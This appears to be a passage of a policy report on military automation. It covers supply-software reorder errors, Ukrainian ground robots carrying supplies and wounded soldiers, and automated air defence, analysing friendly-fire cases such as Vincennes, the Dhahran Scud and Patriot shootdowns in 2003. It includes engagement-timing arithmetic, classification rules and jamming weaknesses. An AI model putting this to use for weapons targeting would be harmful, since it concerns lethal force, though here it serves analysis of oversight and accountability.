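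An artillery battery shows what a bad figure can do. Suppose that it fires 200 shells a day, delivery takes two days and the commander wants 100 shells in reserve. The supply software should place an order when stock falls to

200 × 2 + 100 = 500 shells.

If the record shows 400 more shells than the battery has, the software will not order more until only 100 are left. Those will last half a day, and the guns will then have nothing to fire for a day and a half. Because the calculation itself is correct, anyone who checked it without counting the shells would approve it.

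Missing information can have a similar effect on schedules. In one of their examples, software finds two F-35s and two available pilots for a strike but has no record of whether the pilots are qualified to use the chosen missile. Somebody has to ask the squadron, because a scheduler that treats a missing record as permission may produce a plan that cannot work.

Software can also follow the wrong priorities even when its data is perfect. In the airlift example, suppose a small aircraft breaks down after the forward runway closes, so only four of the six loads can go. If the software is told to deliver as many tonnes as possible, it will send the two vehicles and the ammunition and leave behind the field hospital, which weighs little. If the commander gives the hospital a high enough priority, it will go and a load of ammunition will wait. The software cannot determine which choice is right,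 so a person should see which loads a schedule leaves behind as well as those it delivers.

Supply records can reveal military plans, as well as the weak points that Garrett Lee warned a chatbot could piece together from them. A rising stock of shells and fuel near one stretch of the front suggests where an attack will begin. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that the services should stop treating such data as administrative and share it as "warfighting information". Their case for sharing is sound, but if every planner could see what each unit has in a single database, an intruder could see it too. They suggest filtering what each user receives by classification and need, which reduces the risk but leaves users with less of the shared picture.

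### When software places the order

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose that Maven keep an up-to-date draft ammunition order, which would be advice that a commander could review and send at any time. If the software sent the order itself whenever the recorded stock fell to 500 shells, it would be controlling the supply line, because trucks would leave without anyone having approved that delivery. Switching the software from advising to controlling might require only one new setting.

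Maintenance software can also move from advising to controlling in stages. Software that prompts an inspection of a helicopter's gearbox is giving advice. If it automatically orders a replacement, it controls supplies, and if it automatically grounded the helicopter, it would control operations. The services have begun letting units order parts before the old ones break, which makes it more useful to connect failure forecasts to parts orders.

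Automatic ordering makes sense for cheap, common parts. An error usually results in a surplus part, and a clerk can cancel an order that has not yet left the depot. But an ammunition order can send drivers down a road under drone attack, so an unnecessary delivery may get people killed. A commander could allow automatic orders up to a certain quantity on safe routes and require approval for anything else. People would then use most of their judgement to set the reorder level, the quantity and the permitted routes, and would have to revise them as the fighting changed.

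Automatic orders can also conflict. If twenty batteries each order 500 shells from a depot that holds 5,000, every order may be justified, but the depot can fill only half of them. Software that fills orders as they arrive will supply the batteries that ordered first, even if others are under heavier attack. To avoid that, a commander has to decide in advance which units should go short.

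## Carrying supplies and wounded soldiers: ground robots in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the last 15 to 20 kilometres of a supply run are the most dangerous, and the army increasingly uses ground robots for them. These small vehicles, on wheels or tracks, take ammunition, food, water and batteries forward and bring wounded soldiers back. They fall under control in this report's categories, but AI has done little of the driving so far. A person with a screen and a controller gives most of the instructions.

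### The kill zone

Reconnaissance drones watch the ground near the front almost constantly. When one finds a vehicle or a stretcher party, a pilot can steer a small first-person-view (FPV) drone into it using video from the FPV drone's camera. Russian forces can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the front, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026).

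*Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how soldiers move supplies from trucks to pickups, then to motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally to their own backs. Each transfer reduces the load and adds movement that Russian drones can spot. A director of the robot maker RoverTech says in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone* that carrying 500 kilograms to a position can take ten soldiers, whereas one robot can make several such trips in a night.

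Wounded soldiers have to travel back over the same ground. Ukraine's chief military surgeon, Kostiantyn Humeniuk, says in Small Wars Journal's *The Robot Medics of Ukraine’s Frontline* (2025) that the army has lost the "golden hour", the period in which treatment is most likely to save a badly injured person. Many soldiers have lost limbs because they were evacuated late and their tourniquets stayed on too long. Sometimes soldiers can be treated before they are moved. Vivdych's *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot* (2026) describes a man who, in autumn 2026, needed more than a litre of blood at his position before a robot could carry him 14 kilometres.

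### Missions, loads and losses

Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 31,398 ground-robot missions in October 2026, or one every 85 seconds. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports that this was a record and more than four times January's 7,511. The monthly totals in Channel 24's *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК* (2026) add up to 171,253 missions for the first ten months of the year.

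The ministry takes these numbers from a system that gives units points they can exchange for equipment after each successful mission. Units therefore have good reason to record every success, and the totals leave out failures. Much of the early growth came from new users. The number of units with ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May, according to *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026), while missions per unit stayed at a little over 60 a month.

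Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026) reports that Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov wants robots to carry all front-line supplies. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share they carry now. The highest claims come from units that specialise in robots. One regiment puts its share at up to 90 percent, and a battalion commander gives about 80 percent for the Third Army Corps in EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). The corps's commander, Andrii Biletskyi, says it operates half of all the army's ground robots, so its share does not represent the rest of the army.

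UNIAN's *Командир Третьего корпуса Билецкий в комментарии The Guardian* (2026) nevertheless puts the share for the whole army at 90 percent in early 2026. This is hard to believe. In its first year, the Third Corps made about 20,000 runs carrying nearly 4,000 tonnes, according to *Biletskyi* (2026), or more than 18,000 carrying 4,500 tons, according to Kohanets in *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers*. That is roughly 200 to 250 kilograms per run. At 250 kilograms, January's missions would have delivered about 60 tonnes a day along a front of 1,200 kilometres, or 50 kilograms per kilometre, which is about what one soldier can carry.

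Evacuations are a small part of the robots' work. The corps's robots evacuated more than 600 wounded soldiers that year, about three for every hundred runs. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) puts the robots' share of all medical evacuations at no more than 0.3 percent. That could be right if the total includes every transfer between medical posts and hospitals, but the report doesn't define the total.

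The ministry says its forces hit 4,073 Russian ground robots between January and 23 November (Fraza, *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів*, 2026), but it does not appear to publish how many robots it has lost. A lieutenant in the Third Corps told The Guardian that his unit loses about three robots a day. In 2025, a company commander in another brigade reported two losses in 60 missions. At that rate, a robot would have about a 50% chance of surviving 20 missions, which is acceptable for carrying water but worrying when the cargo is people.

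### What the machine does by itself

The operator drives the machine, watches what it does and makes the key decisions, according to Ihor Shmyryov, who heads the ground-robot department at Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster. The more automatic functions are at very different stages.

| Function | What the robot does without the operator | Use in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Carries out steering commands only | Regular |
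| Link switching | Changes to the best available connection | In service with some units |
| Set points | Steers from one marked position to the next | Limited, and not yet reliable |
| Obstacle avoidance | Steers round things in its path | Simple obstacles; otherwise trials |
| Return on link loss | Drives back to where the signal was good | Training-ground tests |
| Leader following | Repeats the path of the vehicle ahead | No public account of front-line use |

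To follow set points, a robot compares its position with the next point on the route and turns towards it. It needs satellite navigation, which the enemy can jam, or a substitute. A list of points also won't show a new crater between two of them. Using coordinates doesn't make a robot autonomous. A Ukrainian brigade had to guide a robot blindly by coordinates when it brought out three wounded men on the one vehicle in rain and fog, according to ArmyInform's *Evacuation of three wounded using a UGV* (2026).

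In leader following, each vehicle keeps a set distance from the one in front, which would let one operator move several loads. But a line of vehicles is easier to spot than a single vehicle, and Ukrainian units try to send small loads by many routes.

The most advanced trial took place in autumn 2026, when the Lava regiment of the National Guard sent a robot down a 20-kilometre supply route. Another robot first drove the route and measured the terrain with laser pulses, and software used the measurements to build a three-dimensional model. The supply robot then located itself in the model while its cameras detected the road, its edges and any obstacles. Software drove 93 percent of the route and an operator drove the other 1.4 kilometres, according to *93% of route without operator*, although some reports called the trip fully driverless.

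This is a real advance, but the percentage overstates what the software can do if the 1.4 kilometres were the hardest part. Someone also had to get the mapping robot through the kill zone first, and a single bomb can make the model inaccurate. The regiment calls evacuation a possible next step.

### Mud, craters and a weak signal

Defense One (2026) reports that a ground robot needs constant attention, whereas an aerial drone can fly to set points by itself, and can circle and reconnect after a short interruption. An aircraft that keeps flying straight for two seconds will usually hit nothing, but a ground robot moving at 15 kilometres an hour covers eight metres in that time, far enough to end up in a ditch.

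Maksym Shtrul, who commands a company in Ukraine's 1st Separate Medical Battalion, lists the obstacles ground robots face in Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation*. A glide bomb can leave a hole five metres deep in a road that was clear when the crew planned the route. Fallen trees, rivers and mud also stop robots. Software that recognises a road from its edges, as a driverless taxi does, has few edges to detect on churned clay or in undergrowth.

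The signal is weaker near the ground too. On perfectly flat land, two antennas at heights of *h*₁ and *h*₂ metres have a clear line between them up to a distance of about

3.6(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres.

Radio range is 15 kilometres with one antenna a metre above the ground on the robot and another on a ten-metre mast. A relay drone at 100 metres extends it to 40 kilometres, but trees, ruins and ditches can block the signal much sooner. One of the medical battalion's own robots has enough fuel for 200 kilometres, but communications limit its operating distance to about 15, a crew member explains in dev.ua's *This is the last chance for the wounded to stay alive*.

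Crews therefore combine several links. Nobody can jam a fibre-optic cable, but shrapnel can cut it. Starlink works over longer distances, but the connection often can't carry continuous video, and since mid-2026 Russia has fielded new equipment to jam it. CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline* describes a robot that has 16 connection points and switches among them automatically. This automatic switching probably helps casualties more today than any self-driving software does.

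### An evacuation near Pokrovsk

On 15 October 2025 Fedorov, then first deputy prime minister, published a video of a rescue by a Zmiy, a wheeled armoured robot made by RoverTech. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian robot survives artillery, mines and FPVs to save wounded soldier*, two soldiers ran out of a tree line with a wounded comrade, loaded him into the vehicle and had barely got clear when a shell exploded about 20 metres away.

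The Zmiy, which has a top speed of about ten kilometres an hour, drove towards the rear and sometimes sheltered under foliage. It survived artillery, a mine, an FPV drone and small-arms fire. The account mentions several hits from 152-millimetre shells, which must mean fragments or near misses, since a direct hit would have destroyed such a small vehicle. According to RoverTech, the fire cut communication for an hour and a half. The crew then regained control and drove the man to medics, who saved his life.

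All of this comes from a minister and a manufacturer who both want to promote ground robots, although the video supports their account of the loading and the shellfire. Neither explained what the vehicle did during those 90 minutes or whether anyone could speak to the man inside.

Other crews prepare for such a gap. In Shtrul's company, a specialist plans the route, a medic stays in contact with the casualty and helps prepare him for loading, and operators watch the signal. If they expect to lose it, they can first drive the robot into cover. In March 2026, the same battalion collected a soldier with mine wounds. Medics had already advised his comrades remotely on packing the wounds, and staff talked to him through a speaker in the capsule during the mission, which lasted 5 hours and 15 minutes, according to ArmyInform's *Rescue of Private “Spartak”* (2026).

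In the best-known rescue, a soldier lay wounded in a Russian-held settlement for 33 days. Six attempts failed, and six robots were lost, before a seventh reached him, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground drone evacuates wounded soldier despite mine blast and UAV strike* (2025). Soldier magazine's *Robot rescue* adds that he climbed into its armoured capsule himself and later lost his injured limb. The robot covered 64 kilometres, 37 of them on a damaged wheel, in just under six hours. ArmyInform's *Rescuing a soldier on the 11th attempt* (2026) gives the same distance and duration for another rescue, so somebody may have copied the numbers. Armies also publicise their successes, and these stories cannot show how many patients died on the way.

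### A robot or a stretcher party

Suppose that a medic and two stretcher bearers walk out to a casualty and carry him back. Three people cross the dangerous ground on the way out and four on the way back, which makes seven individual crossings. If each carries a risk *p* of death, the expected number of deaths is about 7*p*. With a robot only the casualty crosses, at a risk *r*. The robot saves lives overall if

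*r* < 7*p*.

If the risk of death were 4 percent per person on foot and 10 percent by robot (invented figures), the expected deaths would be 0.28 and 0.10, so a commander should send the robot. But the wounded man's risk rises from 4 to 10 percent, and he has no medic beside him if he starts to bleed again. In UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission*, one platoon commander admits that the wounded do not always agree to ride. Those who refuse may be judging their own risk correctly.

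Using a robot doesn't always spare other soldiers from having to rescue the casualty. On one mission, a drone hit the vehicle about four kilometres into the return journey, and soldiers from a neighbouring unit had to get the casualty out, according to Militarnyi's *UGV Armored Pod Rescued Wounded Soldier During Evacuation at Frontline*.

Units disagree on when to use robots to evacuate the wounded. The 3rd Assault Brigade says it now uses them for all its battlefield evacuations. In Militarnyi's *Khartiia ground drone evacuates wounded soldier 12 km from the front line*, the head of another brigade's robot department calls them a "last resort" when no safer option exists. Both policies can be reasonable. Where no stretcher party could survive the trip, a unit has to weigh the risk of moving a wounded soldier by robot against the risk of leaving him where he is.

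### When a patient dies on the way

No public inquiry seems to have settled who is responsible when a casualty dies in an unattended vehicle. If the vehicle is remotely controlled, responsibility should be divided much as it is for an ambulance. The commander is responsible for choosing the robot over the alternatives, the medic for judging the casualty fit to travel, and the operator for the driving. If Russian fire kills the casualty, an operator who drove sensibly has done nothing wrong. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need the video, the commands sent to the vehicle and a record of when the link failed.

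Self-driving software would complicate this. The Lava regiment wants one "dispatcher" to manage several robots. If two robots carrying wounded soldiers get stuck at once, one patient has to wait, and the officer who decided how many robots a dispatcher may supervise should be accountable for that delay.

The crew must also decide before departure what the robot will do if it loses its connection. An empty outbound robot can wait under trees or turn back. If it is carrying a patient, waiting leaves him exposed and untreated, while driving on may tip him into a crater. A module described in TechUkraine's *Lanka Robotics* can keep a robot on course or return it to the last point where it had a stable connection. On the return trip, that point may be closer to the enemy. The best default for a robot carrying a patient seems to be to wait briefly in cover, then drive slowly back along its outbound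 route, though there may be new mines on it. Lanka plans a function for retracing successful routes but has not yet finished it.

### One chassis for shells, patients and guns

Both Russia and Ukraine are parties to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which protects medical transports. A vehicle qualifies while a competent authority assigns it exclusively to medical work, even temporarily, and it does not need a driver. A supply robot could therefore be protected during a single evacuation, but not while it also carries shells. A mounted machine gun would very probably end that protection, since medical personnel may carry arms only to defend themselves and their patients, which lawyers generally take to mean light personal weapons. The wounded soldier remains protected even if the robot is not, because the law forbids attacks on soldiers who are out of the fight.

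A Russian pilot can seldom see from above what a robot is carrying. If the Third Corps carried one patient per evacuation, and only on the way back, about one in 67 of its robot journeys had a patient aboard, so a pilot has little reason to suspect that an unmarked robot is an ambulance. A red cross would identify it, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's frontline is place where humans can't survive alone* accuses Russia of deliberately attacking medical vehicles. If it is right, the marking would only make the robot easier to find. Shtrul, who does not think that Russia systematically hunts robots, values them partly because crews can hide them in vegetation.

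A separate medical vehicle would make the legal claim clearer. The officer who called robots a last resort wants one for technical reasons, because carrying patients requires a safer and more reliable vehicle than carrying ammunition does. But a unit that has lost three robots in a day may have only a supply robot left when someone is wounded.

Manufacturers also build armed versions on the same chassis. Combat makes up only about 2 percent of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot tasks, and results vary. According to Biletskyi, one robot with a heavy machine gun held positions for a month and a half. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Russian drones defeated the attack, in which no soldiers accompanied the robots.

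Control of a ground robot is no longer non-combat when the robot's action can itself be an attack. If the robot carries a gun, the boundary is fairly clear, because software can drive while a person controls the trigger. The boundary is less clear for the "Hyenas" described in Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, which carry 20 kilograms of explosives to Russian dugouts. Software that drives a robot carrying water to a trench could also drive one carrying a bomb to a dugout, and arriving there would be part of the attack.

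## Shooting down missiles and drones: automated air defence

Air defence is the oldest case of machines using force under human supervision. In 1980 the US Navy began deploying the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find an incoming missile and fire at it without an order for each shot. Aegis, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, followed in 1983, and the US Army fielded the truck-mounted Patriot missile battery soon afterwards. All three can handle every step from detecting a target to firing at it, so a mistake can kill people before anyone notices it.

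### From a radar echo to a launch

Suppose a cruise missile is flying towards a warship at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound. Automated air defence systems differ in detail but follow much the same sequence.

1. Detect. The radar picks up an echo that stands out from waves, rain and birds.
2. Track. A computer joins successive echoes into a path and calculates height, speed and heading.
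3. Classify. The computer compares the path with stored descriptions of threats. It also sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically.
4. Rank. If there are several threats, the one that will arrive soonest usually comes first.
5. Assign. The computer picks a weapon that can reach the target in time.
6. Fire. The weapon shoots, and the radar checks whether the target is still there. Phalanx also tracks its own shells and corrects its aim.

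Most of this runs on fixed rules that engineers and crews write down in advance. An invented example might be to fire at anything that flies faster than 150 metres a second, will pass within 200 metres of the ship and gives no friendly reply. If an object at distance *r* is heading *θ* degrees away from the ship and keeps straight on, it will miss by

*r* sin *θ*.

At five kilometres, an object heading one degree off the ship would pass 87 metres away, so the gun would fire. An object ten degrees off would miss by almost 900 metres, so the gun would not fire. An officer can read such a rule and predict what the gun will do, but the rule covers only the situations its writers thought of. During the Gulf War of 1991, the Phalanx on the frigate Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at chaff, metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse missiles. Some of the shells hit the Missouri.

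Crews choose how much of the sequence the machine completes by itself.

| Mode | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks objects and displays them | Picks the target and fires |
| Semi-automatic | Classifies, ranks and proposes a weapon | Approves each engagement |
| Automatic | Completes every step, including firing | Watches and can order it to hold fire |

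The person is in the loop in the first two modes and on the loop in the third. Aegis has more settings than the table shows, and its crew can vary them by type of target. For example, the crew might set the system to respond automatically to low, fast missiles but to require approval before firing at aircraft. The US directive on autonomous weapons exempts many supervised defensive systems of this kind from the senior review described in a later section.

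### Where the seconds go

A missile that the radar detects at 20 kilometres and that flies at 300 metres a second will hit the ship in about 67 seconds. The crew has less time than that to act if they want to destroy it at least five kilometres away with an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres a second. The interception distance and interceptor speed are invented but plausible.

- The missile reaches the five-kilometre line after 50 seconds.
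- The interceptor needs five seconds to get there, so it must leave by second 45.
- Tracking takes five seconds, identification ten and the launch itself two, which leaves 28 seconds for a person.

In general, if *R* is the detection range, *d* the distance of the interception, *v* the missile's speed, *u* the interceptor's speed and *m* the time for the machine's own steps, a person has

(*R* − *d*) ÷ *v* − *d* ÷ *u* − *m*.

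If the captain wants time for a second shot in case the first misses, the time available shrinks further. The first interceptor has to meet the missile by second 40, eight kilometres away, to allow five seconds for checking the result. That means launching at second 32, which leaves a person 15 seconds.

| Target | Speed | Detected at | Time to impact | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile | 300 m/s | 20 km | 67 s | 28 s |
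| Cruise missile flying lower | 300 m/s | 15 km | 50 s | 11 s |
| Supersonic missile | 900 m/s | 20 km | 22 s | None; the machine's steps are 5 s too slow |
| Attack drone | 50 m/s | 20 km | 400 s | 278 s |
| Attack drone, against a gun that hits at 1 km | 50 m/s | 5 km | 100 s | 62 s |

These are the times for a single target. If four cruise missiles arrive together, a crew with 28 seconds has seven seconds for each. Phalanx, a last-resort gun, reaches only about a kilometre and a half. A cruise missile covers that distance in five seconds, so the gun would be useless if a person had to approve each burst.

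The case for automatic fire therefore depends on how much time the crew has. It is strong for fast missiles and much weaker for a lone drone seen from far away, because the crew has minutes to look at it. Aircraft are somewhere in between, and most of the worst accidents involved them.

### A correct radar picture and a wrong report

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and military aircraft used. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down and killed all 290 people aboard. The official account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), by a team under Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

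Aegis had measured the aircraft's path correctly. According to the findings summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded that it was descending at the speed of a fighter. Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles fired, and they hit the airliner nine miles away. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* reports that the ship's data tapes contain only an ordinary Mode III identification signal, although several people in the control room reported a Mode II code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. A nearby American ship, the Sides, had the airliner on its own radar and judged it non-hostile seconds before the launch.

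Fogarty's team thought that stress and fixation on the expected attack had led the crew to distort what they saw. Another explanation is that Aegis reused a track number. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, which reposts a popular account of the disaster, says that the Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474. Aegis then adopted the Sides' number for it, 4131, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, he got an accurate report on the jet instead of the airliner.

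If this is right, "human error" is only part of the explanation. The computer had correct data on both aircraft, but it changed what a number referred to in the middle of an emergency. The Pentagon seems to have accepted that the equipment contributed. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, and nobody was disciplined.

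The disaster also weakens the assumption that a person's approval always makes a weapon safer. The crew were supposed to provide judgement, but they misreported the airliner's altitude and speed. A fixed rule to fire only at fast, descending targets would have spared the airliner.

### Patriot in two wars

Patriot's best-known failure in 1991 happened on 25 February at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, where a battery failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile. The missile hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. The Register (2004) quotes the congressional auditors' conclusion that a software problem in the weapons control computer was responsible. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, but a tenth has no exact binary form, and the stored value was too small by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours of running, or 3.6 million tenths, the error had grown to a third of a second. A Scud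 travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place. The failure involved no human misreading, and the operators could not have seen the error on their screens. Restarting the computer would have cleared it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot worked well against missiles. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, counted eight certain successes and one probable success. But Patriots also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

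The system first misclassified both aircraft, labelling one as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. A British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the stored description of an anti-radiation missile was so broad that a descending jet could match it.

The IFF exchange should have caught the mistake. The Defense Science Board found that IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The British inquiry thought the Tornado's own IFF equipment had probably broken down. Batteries also had poor connections to other radars and headquarters, so their crews had few other sources to consult.

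The operators' training had prepared them for a different kind of war. The battery's protocol was largely automatic and they had learned to trust the software, which makes sense against a heavy missile attack. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) says that control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years, while their skill at tracking everything else in the air declined. MIT OpenCourseWare slides on the system's design (2004) add that false targets cluttered the display and that simulators did not prepare operators for them. The operators' trust in the software resembles automation bias, but the Army had taught them to rely on it.

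Even a very low rate of classification errors can be too high. The system shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or one for every 20,500, and by that measure it treated 99.995 percent of friendly flights correctly. But it had only nine enemy missiles to shoot at, so two of its eleven engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives that percentage and calls it unacceptable. It is so high because nearly everything in the sky was friendly, the same base-rate problem that caused Maven's false alarms.

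The Defense Science Board recommended better identification, safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control. Of these, more operator control would help least on its own, because an operator with no IFF reply and no second radar to check against has no better evidence than the computer.

### When the captain decides

In December 2024 a US warship shot down a friendly jet on its captain's decision. The Aegis cruiser Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement. Its crew mistook two returning F/A-18s for anti-ship missiles and fired at both. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's inquiry.

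For weeks, the cruiser's IFF had been breaking down intermittently and the data link that shares aircraft positions had kept dropping out. The crew on watch did not know the IFF was not working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. The inquiry nevertheless held the captain responsible, because he could have understood these problems and allowed for them.

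The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, weak backup from the captain's crew and poor cohesion as causes. It doesn't mention the faulty equipment, which is odd because officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis.

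The IFF fault disabled a safeguard without anyone noticing. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a blog commentary on the case, explains that Aegis sends an IFF query before every missile launch and blocks the shot if a friendly code comes back. A friendly reply is good evidence of a friend, but a missing reply may mean an enemy, an airliner or a broken radio. Because the block depends on a reply, it gives no protection when the equipment fails. A system that also refused to fire after failing its own IFF test would be safer for friendly pilots, but it would leave the ship exposed whenever the IFF broke down.

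The power to stop firing was of little use either. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the inquiry's finding that the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The second missile left the cruiser about a minute after the first jet was hit. An order to stop has to come within seconds to save anyone, whether the weapon is firing automatically or on a captain's command.

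### The Iran war of 2026

Friendly fire brought down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026), the US military's press release, attributes the shootdown to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could easily be mistaken for another Patriot missile accident. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) reports that a Kuwaiti fighter hit them. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, adds that a single F/A-18 pilot fired all three missiles after the jets had appeared on radar and somebody had declared them hostile. The error probably began with that identification.

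They are the only friendly-fire losses among the 81 American aircraft lost or damaged in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026). That is encouraging for ground-based systems, given how many missiles and drones they faced, but the list is provisional and covers only American aircraft.

Missing a target can be as deadly as hitting the wrong one. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Radar did not detect it and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). The Army's report concludes that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties, but a survivor, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, has asked Congress for an independent investigation. Automatic firing would have made no difference, because a system cannot fire at a drone it has not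 detected.

An interceptor can also endanger the people beneath it. On 9 March an explosion injured 32 civilians in Bahrain, including children. The US military blamed an Iranian drone, but twelve days later Bahrain said that a Patriot had intercepted a drone over the area (Landay, Pell and El Dahan, 2026). In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair judge with moderate-to-high confidence that a US-operated Patriot interceptor was passing over the neighbourhood at the time, and they note the absence of Iranian drone debris. The battery's operating mode is not public. Correctly identifying a small drone does not settle whether to fire a large missile over houses to stop it.

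### Four limits and a sky full of drones

On a ship with Phalanx, fairly tight constraints make automatic fire a limited combat function. The gun defends a small area of mostly empty sea and fires only at fast objects heading for the ship. The crew switches it to automatic for a short time, when they expect an attack, and an operator can order it to hold fire.

Cheap drones make all four limits harder to maintain. The defended area may be an airfield beside a town, where shells and interceptors come down among houses. The class of targets also widens. An attack drone flying at 50 metres a second is about as fast as a light aircraft or a helicopter, so the invented rule above, with its threshold of 150, would exclude it. Lowering the threshold to 40 would include the drone, but also a helicopter carrying the wounded. Friendly drones may have no IFF equipment, and a force that flies hundreds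 of them gives the software many more friendly aircraft to misidentify.

The time limit on automatic fire may disappear. Drones can attack on any night for months, so a base cannot confine automatic fire to a few dangerous minutes. At the 2003 error rate, automatic batteries would shoot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 friendly flights past them.

When many drones arrive together, an operator also has less time to approve or stop each shot. Suppose a gun has a range of one kilometre and needs five seconds to destroy each drone. If ten drones arrive together and cross that kilometre in 20 seconds, the gun can destroy four. If an operator takes five seconds to approve each target after it comes into range, the gun can destroy only two. A better procedure is for the operator to approve the whole group in the minute or so before it comes into range, with limits on direction, height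 and time, and then watch for anything that does not belong. This keeps a person in charge, but the approval now covers an area of sky for a period, and the gun may fire on a helicopter that enters the area unless somebody notices it.

More guns and cheaper interceptors would also help. A Patriot missile costs several million dollars and many attack drones cost tens of thousands, so defenders can't afford to fire a Patriot at every drone, even when every shot hits.

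Machine learning has entered air defence mainly through these cheaper weapons. A small drone and a large bird can look alike on radar, so developers train software on camera images or radar signatures to tell them apart. Machine learning also helps with aiming. The SMASH rifle sight, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, uses computer vision to follow a drone that the soldier has selected. The soldier holds the trigger, and the sight releases the shot when it calculates that the bullet will hit. Merops, an interceptor drone that Poland and Romania began to adopt in 2025, uses AI to navigate when jamming cuts its satellite signal and its link to the operator.

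These uses carry different risks. If SMASH aims badly, the bullet usually misses a target that a person has chosen. If a learned classifier labels a friendly drone as hostile while its gun is in automatic mode, the gun shoots the drone down. An officer can read a speed threshold, but the only way to know how a classifier will label a heron in fog is to test it on that case.

### Delay as a risk

On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to get counter-drone weapons to American units faster. It requires officials to treat delay in handling a request as an operational risk, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. ExecutiveGov lists the main provisions:

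- Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. Equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, gets no extensive review.
- A service may not repeat a safety review of a system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.
- If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals while the paperwork continues.
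- Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation.
- If an official has not replied within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's front office.

*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth's corrected guidance, dated 5 November, tells officials to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The correction removes a passage that gave a deputy general counsel a part in coordinating reviews before weapons go into service. It also routes completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change.

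The memo shortens reviews that take months. It does not change the rules on when troops may fire, or shorten the seconds in which a crew identifies a target. Its premise is sound, since a base without a working defence is at risk every night, as Port Shuaiba showed. The memo also tells commanders to weigh both the danger of using a weapon and the danger of waiting.

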